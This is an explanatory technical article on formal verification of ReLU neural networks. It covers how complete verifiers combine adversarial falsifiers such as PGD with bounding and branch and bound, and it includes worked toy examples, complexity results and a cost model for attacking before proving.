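# Combining adversarial search with complete verification of neural networks

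## Proving a property and finding a violation

Neural network verification uses mathematical methods to decide whether a network satisfies a property on every input in a given set, not just the inputs that were tested. The property might be that an image classifier keeps its answer when each pixel changes slightly, or that a network for aircraft collision avoidance never gives a forbidden advisory in a certain range of situations. A program that checks such properties, called a verifier, can finish with a proof that the property holds on the whole set or with a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

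Adversarial attacks search quickly for inputs on which a network fails, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Formal verification can provide that proof, but it often takes a great deal of computation. Most verifiers now combine the two by running an attack first and continuing to look for violations while they build the proof.

### The query and the margin

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to each result. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise, and the activation pattern of a network input records which ReLUs are on. The network is a linear function on any set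 of inputs that share a pattern. Verification is difficult because there are many patterns.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a property that the output must satisfy for every one of them. The standard property is local robustness, which Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, define for classifiers. Take an input x₀ with correct label y₀ and a radius ε. The allowed inputs are all those within distance ε of x₀. In the most common version no single coordinate may change by more than ε. The network gives every label a score, and it is robust at x₀ if the score of y₀ stays above the score of every other label throughout the allowed set. For one allowed input x, the number to watch is

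m(x) = the smallest value of [score of y₀ at x − score of y′ at x], over all wrong labels y′.

This is an example of a margin, a number computed from the network's output that is positive when the property holds at an input and zero or negative when the input violates it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build a margin for any combination of linear inequalities on the output. For a requirement c·y > b, an added final layer computes c·y − b. The margin is the minimum of these values if all the inequalities must hold, and the maximum if one is enough. Extra layers can compute both operations. Every query then reduces to whether a network f with a single output satisfies f(x) > 0 for every x in a set of allowed inputs, which is true exactly when the minimum of f over that set is positive.

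Robustness is the most studied specification, but there are others. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also lists fairness, where two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature must get the same decision, and equivalence, where a small network must agree with a large one to replace it safely. In control engineering, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) verifies that an energy-like function of a system's state falls at each step, which shows that the controller is stable. In practice a query is a pair of files, and the annual competition for verifiers uses ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the specification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

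### Sound, incomplete and complete methods

A falsifier searches for counterexamples, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds. The best-known falsifier, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes gradient steps to reduce the margin and moves back into the allowed set after each step. Every input it evaluates gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, because the minimum cannot be higher than the margin at any allowed input.

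A bounding method computes a lower bound, a value that the margin provably never falls below on a given set of inputs. If the lower bound is positive, the set is safe. Li, Xie and Li describe attack and verification as estimating the same quantity, attack from above and verification from below.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a query safe when a violation exists. A sound verifier may still be incomplete, meaning that it sometimes stops without an answer because its lower bound is negative but the true minimum might not be. A complete verifier, given enough time, answers every query correctly with a proof or a counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier that runs on graphics processors, reports a query as verified, falsified or unknown, and it returns unknown when it reaches its time limit before finding an answer.

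### Lower bounds from relaxations

If a network had no ReLUs, finding its minimum output over a box of inputs would be a linear program, which means minimising a linear function under linear constraints, and computers can solve these efficiently. Verifiers regain some of this efficiency by using a relaxation, a simpler description of the network that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot.

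Suppose the verifier has already established that the input z of some ReLU lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the ReLU simply returns z, and if u is zero or less, it returns zero. Neither case needs approximating. A ReLU with l < 0 < u is an unstable neuron, because its input can be positive or negative. For its output r, Bunel and colleagues describe a relaxation with three inequalities:

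r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Plotted against z, these enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the true ReLU and also points no ReLU can produce. Minimising the margin over the relaxed network is again a linear program. Its minimum cannot exceed the true minimum, because the relaxed network allows everything the real network can do. A positive minimum therefore proves the property, while a negative one may mean either that the network violates it or that the triangles are too loose.

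Alpha-beta-CROWN uses a variant that needs less computation. It bounds each unstable ReLU with one line below and one line above, and substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it reaches the input. This gives an inequality f(x) ≥ a·x + b that holds on the whole box. The right-hand side is smallest when each coordinate is at its lower end if its coefficient is positive and at its upper end if it is negative. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

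A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows that the choice of bound can determine whether a property is proved. It has two inputs between −2 and 2 and two ReLUs, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The output is y = −a − b and the property is y > −5, so the margin 5 − a − b must be positive. Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, tracks the range of each quantity separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and the margin is at least 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is poor because a and b can never both be positive, and interval arithmetic ignores this. The triangle relaxation bounds both ReLUs in terms of s = x₁ + x₂. It gives a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2, hence a + b ≤ 4, so the margin is at least 1 and the property holds.

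### Branch and bound

Even good relaxations usually leave some queries undecided on larger networks. Branch and bound, an optimisation technique from 1960, turns an incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier. The verifier bounds the margin, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats the process on each part. Each part, called a subproblem, consists of the original query and the constraints added by the splits that produced it.

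Verifiers usually split on an unstable neuron. One subproblem gets the constraint z ≥ 0, under which the ReLU returns z, and the other gets z ≤ 0, under which it returns zero. Both have one fewer ReLU to relax, and the new constraint often tightens the bounds elsewhere. In the toy network, interval arithmetic alone succeeds after one split. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, a lies between 0 and 4 and the input of b cannot be positive, so b = 0 and the margin is at least 1. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the roles of a and b swap and the bound is the same. The verifier doesn't have to split on b because the constraint from splitting on a also makes b stable. *Learning to Split* (2025) credits this kind of bound tightening with speeding up verification significantly, since each neuron that becomes stable is one fewer to branch on.

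A verifier can instead split the range of one input in half. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs, but it works poorly on large networks such as image classifiers. For those networks, they developed a rule for choosing which ReLU to split. They also showed that Reluplex and Planet, two earlier verifiers from research on automated logical reasoning, are special cases of branch and bound.

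Splitting on neurons always terminates. Once a subproblem fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear on it, so the relaxation is exact and a linear program finds the true minimum. With N ReLUs, there are at most 2^N such subproblems. The verifier rarely has to fix every ReLU, because it discards a subproblem as soon as its lower bound is positive.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes two ways the search can end. The verifier proves the property if it finds a lower bound above zero for every subproblem, and disproves it if it finds one allowed input that violates the property in the real network. Such an input ends the search immediately, even if many subproblems are still open. A point that violates the property only in the relaxation is a spurious counterexample, which doesn't show whether the property holds.

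### Checking a violation and checking a proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by confirming that the input belongs to the allowed set, running the network on it once, and looking at the sign of the margin. Rounding error aside, the result does not depend on how the verifier found the input or whether the verifier's code has bugs.

A verdict of "safe" is harder to check than a counterexample. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, observed that verifiers typically gave no evidence for this verdict, although researchers had found errors in such tools. They extended Marabou, a verifier built on linear programming, to output a proof. The proof is a tree that mirrors the branch and bound search. Each internal node records a split, and each leaf contains a proof that no counterexample can exist under the constraints leading to it. The leaf's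 proof is normally a list of multipliers, one for each linear equation in the subproblem. Adding the equations, each scaled by its multiplier, gives an equation between zero and an expression that the known bounds keep below zero, which is a contradiction. A checker only has to walk the tree and do this arithmetic.

The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it. The team tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for airborne collision avoidance, with four properties each. Marabou found 113 of the 180 queries safe, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per safe query. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, also counted the intermediate facts that the verifier stores. With these included, the average ACAS Xu proof had about 302,000 entries. Removing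 unneeded entries reduced this to about 53,000 and cut the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8. The unreduced proofs were so large that Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 queries.

Each of these networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Checking a counterexample for one of them takes five multiplications of a 50-by-50 matrix with a vector, plus a small first and last layer. A proof, however, has to account for up to 2^300 activation patterns, or about 10^90, so a proof with 13,000 leaves avoids almost all the work of checking each pattern separately. Bounding makes complete verification possible, although the proofs are still large.

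A single violation disproves the property, so it makes sense to look for one before attempting a proof. But a failed attack, however long it runs, does not reduce the set of inputs that a proof has to cover.

### What NP-completeness implies

Complexity theory makes the imbalance precise. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For ReLU networks and linear constraints, the question of whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and is at least as hard as every other question in the class.

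The original proof that deciding whether a violation exists is in NP, given in the Reluplex paper, had a gap. It guessed a violating input and ran the network on it, but it never showed that some violating input has a short description, and a real number can need infinitely many digits. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof by guessing the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, a linear program either finds a violating input or shows that the pattern contains none, so whenever a violation exists, some violating input has a short description. The paper also showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

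The opposite question, whether the property holds for every allowed input, belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that this coNP-complete question is the one that verifiers such as Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN certify. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the question is coNP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer, one output, and a property that only requires the output to stay below a threshold.

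A method that produced short proofs for all safe queries would show that NP equals coNP, as Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out, and most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. So better tools would probably still produce long proofs in the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm settles all queries in polynomial time. Accepting approximate answers does not help much either, because under the same assumption, according to Li, Xie and Li, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could.

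A violation is quick to check, but it may not be quick to find. NP-completeness suggests that the search can be hard, since a falsifier that always found existing violations in polynomial time would also settle every query in polynomial time. Not every safe query needs a long proof. Where the margin stays well above zero, one bounding pass may be enough, and the proof may then take less computation than a thorough attack.

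The theorems also concern the worst case, and networks trained in practice may be easier to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that adding a little random noise to the weights is not guaranteed to make hard queries easy. The proof encodes a logical formula with m clauses in a one-hidden-layer network, using four ReLUs per clause, so that the network's maximum output determines how many clauses an assignment can satisfy at once. This maximum is m/60 above the query's threshold if the formula is satisfiable, and at least m/60 below it if the formula is far from satisfiable. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/2048 on every weight shifts the output by a smaller amount, which also grows with m, and changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every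 starting network, would therefore give efficient randomised algorithms for all of NP. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard to verify.

Sälzer and Lange note that verification takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how the difficulty grows. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, which a verifier can check one by one. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of logical satisfiability, no algorithm does fundamentally better in the worst case. With one input and one hidden layer, the number of regions grows only in proportion to n, but an image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

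### Two example networks

A network of that smallest kind is enough to illustrate both kinds of search. It has one input x, allowed to range from −1 to 1, and three ReLUs in one hidden layer. Its output is already the margin:

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4 ReLU(x + 1) − 2.4 ReLU(x − 0.2) + 4 ReLU(x − 0.6).

The input of ReLU(x + 1) is never negative on the allowed range, so this neuron is stable. The other two are unstable. Three ReLUs could in principle produce eight activation patterns, but only three occupy a stretch of the range:

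| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 0.2) | ReLU(x − 0.6) | f(x) on this range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.2 | on | off | off | 0.6 + 0.4x |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | on | on | off | 1.08 − 2x |
| 0.6 to 1 | on | on | on | 2x − 1.32 |

The margin rises gently from 0.2 at x = −1 to a peak of 0.68 at x = 0.2. It then drops steeply to −0.12 at x = 0.6 and returns to 0.68 at x = 1. It is zero at x = 0.54 and x = 0.66 and negative between them. The network is therefore unsafe, but its violations take up only 6% of the allowed range. Over the longest stretch, from −1 to 0.2, the margin falls as x moves away from the violations.

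The companion network differs only in its output constant, which is 0.4 instead of 0.2. This raises the whole curve by 0.2 without changing the activation patterns or slopes. The lowest value, again at x = 0.6, is 0.08, so the network is safe by a small margin.

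## How a falsifier searches for a violating input

Both example networks output their margin directly, so a falsifier can start searching immediately. For most queries, it must first turn the property into a loss, a function it can minimise, whose value shows whether an input violates the property. The choice of loss can make the search easier or harder.

### Turning a property into a loss

For a robustness query, the obvious loss is the margin m(x) from the previous section. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) calls it the worst-case logit difference, where a logit is a raw class score. A falsifier can minimise m, but at any input the gradient of m depends only on the wrong label closest to winning there. The search may end at a point where that label comes close but doesn't win, and miss an input elsewhere in the allowed set where another label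 does. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead fixes one wrong label y′ at a time and minimises the score of y₀ minus the score of y′. A classifier with 200 classes then needs up to 199 searches, so the order in which a verifier runs them affects its speed.

Robustness requires the correct label to beat every other label, so one failure is enough for a violation. A property that requires only one of several conditions to hold is harder to falsify, because a violating input must break all of them at once. For example, ACAS Xu property 2 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" is not the highest-scoring of the five advisories. The property holds if any of the four turn advisories scores higher, so a violating input must bring all four down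 to the clear-of-conflict score or below. The margin is the largest of the four differences between a turn advisory's score and the clear-of-conflict score, and a step that lowers the largest difference may raise another.

To avoid confusion between the two cases, each specification in the verification competition describes the violations instead of the property. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that each specification is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of inequalities joined by "and". A falsifier can search each alternative separately, but it must find a single input that satisfies every inequality in that alternative.

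A loss can also represent a violation other than a wrong label. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), a position paper, proposes attacks that make a network contradict prior knowledge about which concepts indicate a class. Ordinary attacks are a special case of these, and the paper argues that the search space shrinks as the number of concepts grows.

### Rewriting general properties for standard attacks

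Most published attacks accept only a classifier, an input, and a label that should not change. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) work around this limit by changing the network rather than the attack. Their tool, DNNF, adds layers before and after the network to make a two-class classifier that gives the wrong answer exactly where the original network violates the property.

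The DNNF paper uses the example of DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. From a camera image, DroNet predicts a steering angle s, in degrees, and a probability p that the drone is about to collide. The property requires s to lie between −5 and 5 if p is at most 0.1. DNNF negates the property and splits the result into cases. This example has two cases, p ≤ 0.1 with s > 5 and p ≤ 0.1 with s < −5. DNNF builds a separate classifier for each case.

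The layer in front of the network maps the unit cube, in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, onto the query's box of allowed inputs. The layer behind it has one ReLU for each inequality. For an inequality a·z ≤ b, this ReLU computes ReLU(a·z − b), which is zero if the inequality holds and otherwise gives the amount by which it fails. DNNF also passes the original input to this layer, so an inequality can involve inputs as well as outputs. The last layer has two outputs, the sum of these ReLUs and a constant zero. For the case with the negative angle, the sum is

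ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(s + 5).

An image with p = 0.3 and s = −2 gives 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. The sum reaches zero only when both inequalities hold, which means the attack has found a violation. (For a strict inequality such as s < −5, DNNF uses the next smaller floating-point number as the limit.) The gradient of a sum depends on every inequality that still fails, which is an advantage over using a maximum. The weakness in this example is that an angle in degrees counts for much more than a probability.

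The method covers any property made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", including properties that compare two networks, which DNNF joins into one. Shriver and his co-authors found that it fully covers 16 of 17 benchmarks from the literature. The exception is a cruise-control property about behaviour over time. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies DNNF to a network learned from a physical system's data, so that standard attacks can search for failures of the system. Any violation must still be tested on the system itself. Agate, the verifier Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, puts all the cases into a single network instead of building one for each.

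### Projected gradient descent

PGD is the standard way to minimise the query's loss. For a box in which each coordinate may differ from x₀ by at most ε, one run works as follows.

1. Choose a starting input in the box, usually at random.
2. Run the network and compute the margin. If it is zero or negative, stop and return the input.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the margin along each input coordinate.
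4. Move every coordinate a fixed distance α in the direction that lowers the margin.
5. If a coordinate has left its allowed range, put it back at the nearest end. Return to step 2 unless the step limit has been reached.

Steps 3 to 5 make up the update formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇m(xₜ)) ).

Here ∇m is the gradient, sign replaces each of its entries with −1, 0 or 1, and Π is the projection back into the box. PGD uses the sign because the limit ε applies to each coordinate separately. When each coordinate can move by at most α, a linear function decreases the most if they all move by the full α. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single such step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps from the original input, and PGD usually adds the random start.

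In the violated example network from the previous section, the margin at x = 0 is 0.6 and its slope is 0.4, so PGD moves left. After ten steps with α = 0.1, it reaches x = −1, where the margin is 0.2. The next step would go to −1.1, but the projection returns it to −1, and the search makes no further progress. A different step size would not help, because the slope is positive from −1 to 0.2 and every step that starts in that range goes left.

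The same attack succeeds from a starting point to the right of 0.2. Starting at 0.3, it visits 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, where the margin is −0.12. Starting at 0.9, it moves left and also reaches 0.6. The step size does matter here, because the violations occupy an interval only 0.12 wide. With α = 0.3, a search that starts at 0.45 jumps to 0.75, where the slope sends it back to 0.45. It alternates between these two points forever and never reaches a violation.

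### Restarts, momentum and diversified starts

Random restarts are the simplest remedy for a bad starting point. In the example, a uniformly random start lands to the right of 0.2 with probability 0.8/2 = 0.4, and with steps of 0.1 every such start leads to a violation. Ten independent restarts all fail to find a violation with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Graphics processors can run many restarts in parallel. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the PGD attack in alpha-beta-CROWN works on a large batch of starting inputs at once.

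In one dimension, though, the gradient adds little over random guessing. Violations fill 6% of the range, so 100 random guesses all miss with probability 0.94¹⁰⁰, about 0.2%. Ten PGD runs of ten steps take about as many evaluations. The gradient is more useful when there are more inputs. If a network has five inputs and its margin is the largest of f(x₁), …, f(x₅), where f is the example network, then all five coordinates must lie in the violating stretch. A random guess achieves this with probability 0.06⁵, less than one in a million, while a random PGD start succeeds with probability 0.4⁵, about 1%.

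Shriver and his co-authors ran five attacks and one random testing tool on 291 queries about whether two image classifiers agree. PGD, the only attack with random starts, found the most violations. They attribute much of this to restarts, since running PGD again can give a different result. BIM, DeepFool (another gradient attack) and the random testing tool each found at least one violation that no other method found, so a falsifier gains from running several kinds of attack.

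Momentum deals with a different weakness: plain PGD looks only at the current slope, so a small dip in the margin can trap it. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total of past gradients and steps according to its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇m(xₜ)/‖∇m(xₜ)‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ).

The division scales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, and μ controls how much of the past to keep. With one input and μ = 1, each gradient contributes +1 or −1. After three gradients of the same sign, a fourth of the opposite sign still leaves a total of 2 in the original direction, so the search continues that way through the dip. Momentum does not help the run that starts at x = 0 in the example, because every slope along its path points left. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma,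 Bunel and colleagues, 2022) runs MI-FGSM repeatedly on each query with a variety of settings, which also reduces the risk that a badly chosen step size makes the search jump back and forth over a violation.

Random starting points spread evenly over a small box may all produce nearly the same outputs, so searches from them can end in the same place. Output-diversified initialisation spreads out the outputs instead. Before the attack, it draws a random weight for each output and takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the outputs. The example network has only one output, so the sign of the weight determines whether these steps aim to raise or lower it. If the weight is positive, two steps of 0.15 from x = 0 go past the peak to x = 0.3, and from there PGD descends into the violation.

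A falsifier can also use information from earlier searches. De Palma and Urban send a verifier many similar queries to find out which parts of an input determine a prediction. Their tool, FaVeX, reuses information from previous queries when it searches for an input that changes the prediction. It found such inputs on networks with hundreds of thousands of activations.

### Searches that use no gradients

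Some falsifiers use only the network's outputs, so they work with any activation function. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) presents one such tool, FFN, which also simplifies the loss. FFN picks one output named in the property and tries to make it as large or as small as possible. For the ACAS Xu property about clear of conflict, it tries to raise the clear-of-conflict score. This is a heuristic, since a higher score doesn't violate the property if the score for a turn rises with it. FFN therefore tests the full property on every input it tries and uses the single output only to guide the search.

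FFN alternates between sampling inputs and shrinking the box it samples from. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it draws 150 random points and stops if one is a violation. Otherwise it sorts them into a few good points and many bad ones, picks a good point and a coordinate at random, and narrows the range of that coordinate to cut off the bad points. It then samples again from the smaller box. A run ends after 60 seconds, or when every range is narrower than 10⁻⁶. Shrinking the box can accidentally cut off a violation. If a run finds nothing, FFN starts again with a new random seed.

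FFN found a violation in every ACAS Xu query that nnenum, a complete verifier, reported as unsafe. For properties 3 and 4, the first sample was a violation on each of the three unsafe networks. The hardest listed query took about 70,000 samples and 19 seconds. Das and Mohalik ran FFN 100 times on each query. Of the 43 networks that violate property 2, FFN found a violation in more than 90 runs on 36 and failed in at least 10 runs on the other seven.

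SobolBox is a recent falsifier of this kind, entered in the 2026 competition by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first evaluates the network on a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a box more evenly than random points do. It then starts two optimisers from the points with the highest and lowest outputs. One is a particle swarm, which moves many points around the box based on the best results found so far, and the other is a local method that refines a single point. Finally, SobolBox searches for violations close to the best points.

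SobolBox also answers "safe" when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its description calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, because the true range may be wider. SobolBox came twelfth of 13 tools. Its Sobol construction handles at most 21,201 input dimensions, which rules out the competition's largest image networks.

Sampling becomes ineffective long before that limit if the violations are small. Among the falsifiers that Shriver and his co-authors tested, the random testing tool TensorFuzz did best on ACAS Xu. But on 100 queries about steering networks with 30,000 inputs, it found no violations, while BIM found 74 and PGD 73. Gradients make a search over thousands of pixels practical, provided that they point toward a violation.

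### Why a failed attack is not a proof

The 0.6% chance that ten restarts all fail depends on knowing that 40% of starting points lead to a violation. That percentage came from the table of slopes, which describes the whole network. Building such a table for a real network requires examining its activation patterns, which is what a complete verifier does. An analyst who knew which starting points led to a violation would already know that one existed and would not need the attack.

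If 1,000 independent random starts all fail, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of starting points lead this attack to a violation. This does not prove that the network is safe. The true share could still be one in a billion, and even if it is zero, the network may have violations that this attack cannot reach.

A failed search does not establish that a network is safe, as the two example networks show. Starting from x = 0, PGD moves to x = −1 on both. It finds a margin of 0.2 on the unsafe network and 0.4 on the safe one, so it reports no violation in either case.

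### Masked gradients and narrow violations

A gradient is masked when it is zero or misleading although a violation exists. Zhang et al. list masking, along with local minima, among the main reasons gradient attacks fail. For example, consider a network with a single ReLU, g(x) = 0.2 − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1. Every x from 0.7 upwards is a violation, which is 15% of the range. For x below 0.5, the ReLU is off and the slope is zero, so 75% of random starts never move.

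Some architectures mask gradients at every input. The competition includes traffic-sign classifiers that use the sign function as an activation, and its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. An attack on such a network has to substitute the slope of a smoother function or search without gradients. The loss can also mask gradients. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, becomes nearly flat when a network is very confident, and rounding can reduce its gradient to zero. The difference between two scores does not flatten this way, which is one reason to use it in a falsifier.

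Attacks can miss narrow violating regions even when the gradients are informative. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) created such regions on purpose by training 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and correct answers at the inputs that PGD found around them. The training raised the wrong label's score only slightly above the correct label's, because a larger margin made the planted violations easier to find. The team then attacked each network with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of several strong attacks. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted violations.

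On two of the networks, the team measured how far each planted input was from the nearest correctly classified input. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the average was 0.00026. A cube extending this far in every direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed box. The violating region may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has practically no chance of finding it, and a gradient search has to start in the right place or happen to come very close to the region.

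In another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, the violations are isolated points. Each network encodes a logical formula with up to 100 variables, one per input coordinate. An input is a violation only if every coordinate is exactly 0 or 1 and the values satisfy the formula. The violations are therefore corners of a cube, and a random point inside the cube is never one of them. A falsifier designed for this structure can search the corners directly. SobolBox has a separate mode for binary inputs that rounds its samples to 0 or 1, but a formula with 100 variables still has 2¹⁰⁰ corners to search.

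Difficult queries also arise outside these artificial benchmarks, without a planted violation. Zhang and his co-authors report that even small networks that verifiers usually handle well have hard instances, meaning queries that PGD cannot falsify and the best verifier cannot prove. Their attack, BaB-Attack, searches for violations among the activation patterns instead of moving through the input space.

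## Running the falsifier before the proof search

A short attack often finds an easy violation, so most complete verifiers run an attack first and start the proof search only if it fails. A failed attack is not a proof, since strong attacks can miss narrow violations. How long the attack should run depends on how many queries it settles and how much verification time each success saves.

### The usual sequence

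In their tutorial, Li and colleagues describe three stages that alpha-beta-CROWN typically goes through on control problems.

1. PGD looks for a violation. If it finds one, the verifier returns that input and stops.
2. If the attack fails, the verifier bounds the margin once over the whole input box, without splitting. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds and the verifier stops.
3. Otherwise, branch and bound begins, using the neuron bounds from the second stage as its starting point. The verifier also attacks the smaller boxes as it creates them.

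On the unsafe example network, PGD with random restarts almost always finds a violation near x = 0.6, which ends the run before any proof search. On the safe network, the attack fails and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.496, which is inconclusive. The verifier then splits on ReLU(x − 0.2). The lower bound is 0.4 where x ≤ 0.2 and 0.08 where x ≥ 0.2, so this one split completes the proof.

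Li and colleagues note that a user can order falsifiers and verifiers differently to suit the property and the time available.

### Attack budgets and time limits

*networkVerificationOptions*, MathWorks' documentation for a MATLAB interface to alpha-beta-CROWN, lists default settings in which PGD runs before the bounding stage, uses 64 random restarts of 100 steps each, and stops at the first violation. The step size starts at one eighth of each coordinate's allowed range and shrinks with a decay factor of 0.99 as the attack proceeds.

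On the unsafe example network, the first step would be 0.25, but the violating interval is only 0.12 wide. If the decay applies at every step, the step size falls below 0.12 after about 75 steps, and the search can no longer jump over the interval. Every run that starts to the right of 0.2 then succeeds. The chance that all 64 runs start to the left of 0.2 is 0.6⁶⁴, less than one in 10¹⁴.

The defaults are small compared with the attacks researchers use to test hard queries. They allow 6,400 gradient steps in total, while the PGD attack that Zhou and colleagues ran on their planted violations used up to five million. A first attack of this size will probably find only the easier violations.

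Restart counts and time limits vary by benchmark and tool. The configuration file *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, by zhouxingshi, sets 100 PGD restarts for one competition benchmark. De Palma and colleagues adapted the OVAL verifier for their experiments, where it has 1,800 seconds per query, including its repeated momentum attacks. The default limit in alpha-beta-CROWN's Python interface is 360 seconds, but Li and colleagues reduce it to 30 in an example where the user needs only rough bounds.

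The verifier's time limit caps how much time an attack can save. With a limit of 360 seconds, finding a violation first saves at most 360 seconds. The attack may also turn an "unknown" into a definite answer, which can matter more than the time saved.

### When attacking first saves time

In a simple model, whether running the attack first saves time depends on four quantities. Let q be the share of queries that are violated, and r the share of those for which the attack finds a violation. Let v be the average time the verifier would have spent on the queries where the attack succeeds, and a the average time the attack takes.

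The attack adds a seconds to every query. It removes the need for verification in a fraction qr of them, and each of these saves v seconds on average. The average saving per query is therefore

saving = qrv − a,

and attacking first saves time when qrv > a. With q = 0.3, r = 0.9, v = 60 seconds and a = 2 seconds, the saving is 16.2 − 2 = 14.2 seconds per query. If only 1% of the queries are violated, the same attack saves 0.54 seconds and costs 2, a net loss of 1.46 seconds. The break-even point is q = 2/(0.9 × 60), or about 3.7%.

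Stopping the attack at the first violation lowers its average time, a. If a failed attack takes 2 seconds and a successful one takes 0.1 seconds, then with q = 0.3, a falls to 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 1.49 seconds, and the time saved rises to 14.7 seconds.

De Palma and colleagues report results that give realistic values for qr. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a method designed to make the networks easy to verify. With a perturbation radius of 2/255, the networks classified 78.19% of test images correctly on average. The attack failed on 66.39% of all test images, and the verifier proved robustness for 61.97%. Among the correctly classified images, the attack therefore found adversarial examples for about 15%, the verifier proved 79% robust, and 6% remained undecided. At a radius of 8/255, with a variant of the training method,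 the attack found adversarial examples for 38% and the verifier proved 52% robust.

A 2-second attack breaks even when v is about 13 seconds at the smaller radius and about 5 seconds at the larger one. A larger radius allows more violations, so the same attack is more useful there.

Attacking a safe network wastes time, since the attack can only fail, but the delay is often small. De Palma and colleagues report an average verification time of 113 seconds per query at the smaller radius with their best splitting rule, so a 2-second attack would add less than 2%.

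The objection matters more as verifiers get faster. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares complete verifiers on 100 queries about a CIFAR-10 network called Deep. An older verifier based on linear programs averaged 2,751 seconds per query, while the fastest version of the paper's own verifier averaged 5.69 seconds. A 2-second attack would add less than 0.1% to the first time but about 35% to the second.

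The quantity v is hard to estimate because it is time the verifier did not spend. Measuring it requires running the same queries with the first attack switched off, which the MATLAB interface allows through a "skip" setting. The result may be lower than expected, because a verifier that also attacks its subproblems would probably find many of the easy violations soon after starting, even without the first attack.

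### Attacking before or after the first bounds

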